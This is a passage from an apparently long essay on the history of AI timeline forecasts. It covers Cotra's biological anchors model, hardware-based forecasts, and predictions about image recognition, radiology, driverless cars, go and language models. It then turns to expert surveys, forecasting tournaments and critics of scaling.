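These sums are simpler than the real model, which did not use a single gap or a constant rate and so gave a later median. Crox put the corrected numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2030. Still, the table shows why the mistake about algorithms mattered so much. It moves the date by nine years, while an anchor that is ten times too low moves it by only about two at Cotra's growth rate.

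The mistake began with a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that image classifiers of 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match a well-known network from 2012, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers could test improvements directly on a narrow benchmark but not yet on a transformative system. Even the paper's rate would have moved the date only to about 2038. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do, which no longer included matching a 2012 network.

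Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that of the model's four main parts she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The blogger Nostalgebraist objected at the time that she had focused on the wrong parts. Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that she had entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single value. A range would have given much more weight to early dates.

Alexander concludes that the rest of the model was mostly right, but this is hard to know yet, because nobody has built AGI and so nobody knows how much computation it takes. Part of his evidence is how far AI "subjectively feels like it still has to go". *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating that requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong, but this is no easier to establish before AGI is built.

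In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander quotes a more specific criticism from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are very weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. The corrected date of 2030 has the same problem, and matching what many people in the field already expect does not make it more likely to be right.

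### Hardware without a method

The main objection to all these forecasts, which McCarthy made in his joke about Newtons and Einsteins, is that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent until somebody knows how to program or train it. The economist Robin Hanson raised this with Moravec in 1998. Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson noted that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they needed fast computers. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to help with those. If hardware really set the pace, Hanson asked, why not fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest?

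Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in 20 years. Ten researchers with the same total budget could afford enough computing power in 14 years, but they would not yet have made the necessary discoveries, which take luck and many attempts. Moravec thus conceded a good deal to Hanson, because progress in his model depends on the number of people trying things as well as on computing power.

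Moravec's better argument was that cheap computing changes which methods people can try. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to most AI researchers became much cheaper but stayed at about 1 MIPS. When 10 MIPS became common, programs could read printed text using hand-designed features. Above 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec expected learning to become more important as computers improved. He imagined large machines "at the factory" processing the training data and many smaller machines receiving copies of the result. Companies now train and distribute language models in much the same way.

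The record since 2012 mostly supports him on this point. Deep learning, the method that took over that year, was an old idea that fast graphics processors had made practical. Companies have since kept improving it by buying more computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra's report, had expected researchers to find a new paradigm before the 2050s if deep learning was going to take that long. According to Alexander, none had appeared by early 2026, although around 2024 models began to improve faster on long tasks once developers let them do more computation before answering.

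There is also evidence for the objection. The Virginia Tech machine had the power of a human brain by Moravec's 1988 estimate, but in 2004 nobody knew how to make it hold a conversation. Moravec got the hardware forecast right but did not foresee the method. He told Sandberg that more specialised systems seemed "much superior" to neural networks for controlling robots. New ideas have also mattered since 2020. Measured in orders of magnitude, better algorithms account for nearly half of the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

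Progress could be very sudden if the method arrives long after the hardware. Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement How Soon* raises the possibility that someone discovers the "secret sauce" of AI when the computing power to run a human mind is already cheap and plentiful. Language models did not follow this pattern, because training one takes far more computing power than running it. Even after developers had found a workable method, they had to build larger data centres for each big improvement.

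## Deep learning and the predictions made about it, 2012 to 2022

Graphics processors revived backpropagation, a way of training networks of many layers that several research groups discovered in the 1980s. Suppose a unit multiplies its input, 2, by a connection strength of 0.5 and outputs 1, but the right answer is 3. The squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. With a strength of 0.6, the output would be 1.2 and the squared error 3.24, so training should raise the strength. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, finding in one pass whether to raise or lower each connection's strength.

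The procedure worked for small networks, but in the 1980s hardly anyone could get good results from networks with many layers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that many researchers wrongly concluded that such networks were too difficult to train. The three believe the networks had lacked only data and computing power.

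### The ImageNet contest

People had labelled ImageNet's photographs over the internet, and programs competed in a yearly contest to sort them into 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

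The contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, when most earlier collections had held tens of thousands. A network with 60 million parameters could still have memorised them instead of learning what a cat looks like. The team enlarged the training set by cutting slightly different squares out of each photograph and mirroring them, and they switched off units at random during training so that the network could not depend on any one of them. They also used a design suited to pictures, in which each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. This requires 363 connection strengths, which the network reuses across the whole picture, whereas a unit connected to the whole picture would have needed 150,528.

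Training a network consists mostly of simple multiplications, and graphics processors, developed for video games, can do many of them at once. Krizhevsky used two of these processors, each with three gigabytes of memory, and training took five to six days.

Few specialists had expected this. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, most computer vision researchers thought that a system had to be designed by hand, with a detailed understanding of the task. They may have exaggerated, since they were describing an argument they had won. But around that time a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, on the grounds that a network that learns everything gives no insight into how to design a vision system.

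The 2012 paper also predicted that its results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By 2015 the best error rate was below 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task. Results did improve, in only three years, but "simply" was too strong because the 2015 winner also needed a new way of connecting its 152 layers. Some of the people who had been right about vision then started making predictions about jobs.

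### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, quotes his reason, that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that he allowed ten years at most. Hinton compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that he found the argument compelling and that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

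Hinton was extrapolating from results on photographs. The best-known result in radiology came a year later, when a Stanford team published CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. On 420 test images, it scored 0.435 at detecting pneumonia, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that were correct. Other radiologists' readings were used as the correct answers, so both low scores partly reflect how often radiologists disagree.

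Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, explains why results like this did not carry over to hospitals. Most programs answer one question about one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data, where the scanners and patients are different. Developers usually train on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, so the programs make mistakes on unusual images, and one program labels surgical staples as bleeding.

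Doctors also read scans differently when a program is helping them. American clinics adopted earlier software for reading mammograms after it did well in trials. Researchers then analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that had begun using the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

Better accuracy alone would not remove the other obstacles. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists also do other work. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. That share must be higher for those who now read scans from home all day, so the other work is probably a weaker obstacle than it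 was.

Hinton's 2016 advice about training radiologists has proved very poor. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and that employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026.

Gans points out that the forecast about accuracy needs a separate grade. It came true well within five years for some single findings on single types of scan, but after ten years it still has not come true for radiology in general. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports the first version of a test of difficult cases, on which radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. The 2026 version also takes account of how confident each answer is. The Decoder reports that radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 on it and the best of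 16 AI models scored 758. The leading AI models were general-purpose ones such as Claude Fable 5, so the result is weak evidence about programs built for one disease.

Programs that analyze medical images are starting to work alone. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), the Berlin company Vara received the first European clearance in September 2026 for a program that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. Vara says that about 97% of screening images are normal, so the program could take over much of the work of reading them, although the company's main study tested a different way of using it. Hinton now says that his prediction was only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

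### Driverless cars around 2020

Carmakers and technology companies made their promises with dates, and often with numbers.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google (2012): "ordinary people" can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Selected passengers rode with a safety driver from 2017, and a service with nobody at the wheel opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
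| Ford (2016): cars without steering wheels or pedals, in high volume, for a taxi service | 2021 | Did not happen, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of the taxi company Lyft (2016): most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Did not happen |
| Elon Musk of Tesla (2019): "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Tesla had none |

Google's cars had driven about 300,000 miles when Brin spoke and 2 million by late 2016, with test drivers ready to take over. Two million miles is more than most people drive in a lifetime, but it is far too little to show that a car is safe. American drivers have about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of its covering *m* miles without one would be

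e^(−*rm*), with *r* = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

To bring that chance below 5%, *m* must be at least ln 20 / *r*, or about 270 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this calculation in 2016, the year of the Ford and Lyft forecasts. By then Google had driven less than 1% of that distance.

Test driving did not expose self-driving cars to every unusual situation they would meet. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but it classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing in the wrong place. A human driver who has never seen someone wheel a bicycle across a dark road can still predict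 roughly what will happen next.

When a driverless car crashes, the blame falls on the company. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service a year later.

Google's project survived as Waymo, which by September 2026 was running driverless taxis in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The city-by-city estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars. In October the company expanded its coverage by nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

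California requires Waymo to report in more detail, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the figures for the third quarter of 2026. The cars gave 1.53 million rides in September alone. Over the quarter they drove 33.3 million miles, nearly half of them without a passenger. The total was about 17 times as many miles as Google's cars drove in all the years up to 2016. They had 201 collisions, or 6 per million miles, counting even the slightest contact. Waymo's staff helped a car remotely 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles, so the cars do not yet drive entirely unaided. Waymo also kept them off freeways for more than two months, then began returning them at the end of July.

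If "self-driving" means with nobody at the wheel, Brin's modest forecast was about three years late. The forecasts of mass replacement still have not come true. Musk predicted a million vehicles, nearly 300 times as many as Waymo had six years after his deadline.

### AlphaGo

A computer beat a top go player sooner than some people had predicted. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ lines of play, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. Deep Blue's approach also needed a function to evaluate positions, and nobody could write a good one for go, where all the stones are alike and their value depends on the pattern they form. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best go programs, guessed "maybe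 ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

Its engineers replaced the evaluation function with learned networks:

1. A *policy network* learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. Given a position, it assigns a probability to each move, and it came to predict the human move 57% of the time.
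2. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the moves that led to wins.
3. A *value network* learned from another 30 million positions, taken from games of self-play, to estimate who would win.
4. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead from the current position. It judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out to the end.

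The networks also directed the search. In simplified form, AlphaGo next examined the move with the highest

*Q* + *cP* / (1 + *N*),

where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* its probability from the policy network, *N* the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* a setting for how widely to explore. Take *c* = 1. Move A has an average of 0.55 after 99 tries and a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.55 + 0.5/100 = 0.555. Move B has an average of 0.53 after only 4 tries and a probability of 0.2, so it scores 0.53 + 0.2/5 = 0.57, and AlphaGo looks at B. If B's average is still 0.53 after 20 more tries, its score drops to 0.538 and the search goes back to A.

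AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. It worked much like the partnership of person and machine that Dreyfus had recommended, except that a network instead of a person chose which moves to examine. Its reliance on the network was also a weakness. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had hardly considered, because the policy network had given that move a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

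### Language models and scale

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas for how language models improve with size. They measured a model's *loss*. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of data and training, they found

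*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 58,667^0.076 ≈ 2.30. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion, for which it gives 503^0.076 ≈ 1.60. Since e^−2.30 is about 0.10 and e^−1.60 is about 0.20, the larger model typically gives the right token twice the probability. Over ten tokens, that makes the actual text about a thousand times as probable under GPT-3 as under GPT-2.

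The exponent is small, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the loss by only 16%. The formula was valuable because it held over many orders of magnitude, which gave OpenAI a reason to pay for a model a hundred times larger before knowing what it could do.

The formula predicts loss, but nobody had a formula for predicting abilities. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, and the full version almost always did, although nobody had trained either specifically for arithmetic. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, it scored 44% when most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

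Kaplan's group had underestimated the importance of training data. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as GPT-3, and Chinchilla beat much larger models. It scored 68% on the MMLU benchmark, while professional forecasters had expected the best score to be 57% by that June.

Predictions about mathematics were further off. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced a benchmark of school competition problems in early 2021. It reported that the best model solved about 7% of them and that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and it concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as scale. By June 2022 Google's Minerva had reached 50%. Minerva was very large, but it was also given extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its working, and chose the most common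 of many answers. The paper was partly right about the method, though hardly anyone expected the result so soon. The blog Planned Obsolescence collects admissions of surprise, including one from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away.

### Why two came late and two came early

Cars operate in the physical world, where road tests can't be sped up and a mistake can kill someone. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself and lose without harming anyone. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation, because reading a scan is as digital as playing go.

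The reliability a task demands fits all four cases better. AlphaGo missed one very unlikely move, lost a game and still won the match. Early users of language models could throw away a bad paragraph and ask for another. In radiology and driving, the rare mistakes matter most, and training data contains few examples of rare cases. AI advanced in both fields when companies restricted it to parts of the task with fewer surprises, such as clearly normal mammograms or a limited service area.

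The forecasters also predicted different kinds of things. Hinton, Ford and Lyft predicted that machines would replace people in a job, which depends on insurers, regulators and customers as well as on accuracy. People who doubted go and language programs were predicting performance on a task with a score. If Hinton had predicted only that a network would beat a panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia by 2021, his prediction would have come true four years early. Anyone who had predicted in 2020 that language models would replace most professional writers by 2022 would have been wrong, as Ford was.

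## Studies of past predictions, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, 2012 to 2025

Since 2012, several researchers have studied large sets of forecasts from old publications, surveys and tournaments. This is meant to keep them from picking only the forecasts that prove a point, as someone can when collecting single forecasts like Hinton's or Musk's.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature. Ninety-five gave a date for machines with human-level cognitive abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year with a 50% probability, or the median if a source combined several experts. Good's "1994, give or take ten years"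 would become 1994. If someone had dated only a partial or a superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

The forecasts often differed by fifty years, even among experts. The most common choice was a date 16 to 25 years after the forecast, given in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala suspect that both groups chose their dates in much the same way. One common explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but far enough away to spare them embarrassment if they are wrong.

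They had expected experts to do badly. Experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI can do neither. People are also fairly good at estimating how long hard work will take, but not at estimating when someone will have a new idea.

The similarity between experts and non-experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups were so small that a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Armstrong and Sotala also found a similar pattern in 15 forecasts that had already failed. But those 15 were among the 95, and only forecasts with early enough dates could have failed by 2012. A forecast made in 1995 for 2045 could not have failed by then, however poor its reasoning.

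Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds into computers tended to expect it at about the time they would turn seventy, and the journalist Kevin Kelly later named the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that point, about 17% would have done so, so there is little sign of the law. The test covers only this strict version and does not show whether people prefer dates they can expect to live to see.

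### Who was in the sample

Muehlhauser looked at who had made the 65 forecasts in a later version of this collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists of the 1990s and 23 from interviews by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. Together these are about 70% of the total. Kruel asked everyone much the same questions, so his interviews amount to a small survey from two years, and the futurists regularly exchanged ideas.

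The searchers may also have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. One of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded the Singularity Institute, and the website the institute created published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts that the collection had missed, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

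The organisers of a 2006 Dartmouth conference, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the original summer project, asked participants for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reprints the results. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. People with such views have little reason to publish a date, so the collection may have left them out. Predicting "about twenty years" may therefore be typical of people who publish dates rather than of AI researchers in general.

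### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can ask people who would never have volunteered a forecast, but the result still depends on who answers. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of 2040 for their easier version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. Of those 170, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. The response rate was 65% in that group but only 10% in a Greek association of AI researchers. The Oxford group's median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050.

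Respondents to the same survey could tick any number of research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, although Krizhevsky's team had just combined all three to win the ImageNet contest. A third ticked "completely unknown" methods.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest surveys. It tries to contact everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they have shown any interest in forecasting. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found addresses for 92% of the authors from six conferences and journals and offered each $50. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part than others.

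| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Yet the respondents' dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average.

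AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but the group's October 2025 *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 survey as the latest large one, although its answers were more than two years old.

### Why "occupations" gave a later date than "tasks"

The 2023 survey assigned its questions at random, so the 69 years between its two dates did not come from asking different kinds of people. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* explains that Grace meant "task" very broadly, so that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task.

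The difference is already visible in the raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years.

| Question | Median answer for all tasks | Median answer for all occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
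| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The questions that came before the one about all occupations probably influenced the answers to it. Respondents first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first is likely to make people give a later date for all occupations. The most common choice, with 91 answers, was jobs in computing and mathematics, although AI has since advanced unusually fast in these fields. Respondents asked about tasks did not answer these earlier questions. They were also told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, an instruction missing from the occupations version.

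Some respondents may also have been thinking of adoption, since even Sarma and colleagues say the occupation date requires economic deployment. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

Averaging everyone's probabilities, as Grace and colleagues did, also makes the date for occupations unstable. Suppose one person is sure that full automation will come by 2060 and another is sure that it won't come before 2300. Their average is 50% from 2060 to 2300, so a small change in either opinion can move the date when the average passes 50% by centuries. Adamczewski found nearly this split in the data for 2080 and 2100, with one large group giving probabilities near 0% and another giving probabilities near 100%. The average probability for occupations passes 50% early in the twenty-second century but does not reach 80% until 2843.

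The form of the question about tasks also affected the answers. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. The headline date also depends heavily on how the analyst processes the data. Adamczewski merged the answers about tasks and occupations and took medians instead of averages, which gives a 50% chance by 2073, though he is unsure that medians are better.

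### Checking the milestones

The surveys also asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, and many of these forecasts can be graded. Alexander graded them in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023 and judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. Events fell outside their 90% range only once, when AI failed to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

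A similar group answered the same questions in the 2022 survey, but their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
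| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

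Some of these dates had already passed when the 2022 respondents made their predictions. They may have assumed that a survey would include only tasks AI could not yet do. But respondents had expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT reached them three months after the survey closed.

Alexander doubts that the 2016 group was any wiser than the 2022 group. He suggests that people have a feeling for how far away a problem should sound, such as six years for a fairly hard one, and give the same answer whenever they are asked. If the problem is then solved in 2023, those who said "six years" in 2016 look much more accurate than those who said it in 2022. The predicted dates would have moved six years later between the surveys if every respondent worked this way, and not at all if none did and nothing new had happened. The median change was three years, which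 gives his explanation some support.

Five of the six early milestones involved language or code. Most of the overdue ones involved folding laundry or mastering video games, in some cases with very little practice. The even split between early and late milestones therefore came from respondents being too cautious about language and code and too optimistic about physical tasks and games.

The forecasts about mathematics, which Alexander could not yet grade, turned out to be the worst. AI solved famous open problems in 2026, about 40 years before the 2016 group expected it to prove theorems fit for a top journal. The 2022 group's forecast was 29 years earlier but still 11 years too late. "Just right" fairly described the forecasts for milestones due by 2023, but it no longer fits the whole list.

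### Tournaments

Forecasting tournaments recruit people with good records or pay for accuracy, whereas most people who answer a survey have no practice at forecasting and lose nothing by being wrong. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid for a contest on a professional forecasting platform. Its forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% in June 2022 and to pass 50% only in 2025. The language model Minerva passed 50% in June 2022. The forecasters also underestimated progress on the MMLU exam questions, but slightly overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can correctly label pictures altered to fool them.

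The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran from June to October 2022, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, was 2035. The experts' median was 2030. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

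The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. This is only one question, but the superforecasters were also more cautious than the experts about the tournament's other AI benchmarks, and again further from the result. Their good record on elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI. On at least one question in the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, superforecasters were less cautious than experts, expecting AI to handle eight-hour software tasks sooner.

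Alexander followed a Metaculus question about when a fairly modest form of general AI would arrive. Metaculus is a website that scores the forecasts of thousands of volunteers and gives more weight to those with better records. The system had to pass a Turing test, do well on an American university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The combined forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, and then rose again for no clear reason. It fell sharply in April 2022, when Google published PaLM, a larger language model which mainly showed that scaling still worked.

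Metaculus does better on yes-or-no questions about the near future. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared its record on 1,373 of these with that of a simple formula that predicts from past frequencies. Metaculus beat the formula, but its margin was about 30% smaller on the 56 questions about AI. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, so this does not prove that AI is unusually difficult to forecast.

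### Dates for human-level AI that nobody can score yet

Sarma and colleagues name the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses. HLMI has no agreed test, and few of the forecast dates have passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022. It had not arrived by then, which was the likely outcome under a 10% forecast. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027.

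The 2023 respondents expected HLMI by 2047, but they expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These forecasts are inconsistent, because HLMI covers every task and so cannot come before the hardest one. Only about 250 people answered each question about a task, so the three-year gap could be chance. Even so, the HLMI date should have been the later one, because HLMI also includes everything else.

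Forecasts about mathematics and language have been too late, but that doesn't mean HLMI will also arrive earlier than forecast, because its date depends on the last task machines master and not on the average one. If machines prove theorems decades early but still can't wire a house, which the 2023 respondents expected them to be able to do in 17 years, HLMI has not arrived. The early progress would be a better reason to expect a looser target sooner, such as AI that does most office work, because the tasks that machines have mastered early make up much more of it.

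Surveys, forecasting websites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues find this significant and treat the three as independent methods, but the forecasters were responding to many of the same events. Metaculus users moved their dates after GPT-3 and PaLM, the surveyed researchers moved theirs after ChatGPT, and Cotra moved hers partly because the GPT models had impressed her. Their agreement is some evidence that human-level AI is closer than people thought in 2020, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

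Alexander still prefers these forecasts to none. In 2023 he took them to mean that AI able to do anything people can do would probably arrive between 2033 and 2063. He warned readers not to shift that range to correct for a suspected bias, since many of the forecasters had already tried to correct for their own biases. The surveys can hardly support a more precise estimate, because the researchers disagreed so widely. In Adamczewski's merged data, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave more than a 60% chance.

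## Language models, their supposed limits and the ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether language models are the right method. Two of the best-known critics, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, accept that machines could match human intelligence but doubt that a system trained mainly to predict text ever will.

### The case against language models

Marcus, a psychologist, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. He argued that neural networks recognise patterns well but are unreliable when mistakes matter, because they have no dependable way of handling symbols, such as the variables in algebra. The scaling formulas described how well a model predicts the next word, which Marcus thought had little to do with understanding. Larger models had become more fluent without becoming more truthful, and he wrote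 that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He wanted hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic programs.

LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world because nobody bothers to write it down. On a podcast in January 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he gave the example of an object on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

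He also has a mathematical argument. Suppose a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each token, and one wrong token spoils the answer. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000. But the formula holds only if the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrected nine mistakes in ten, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time.

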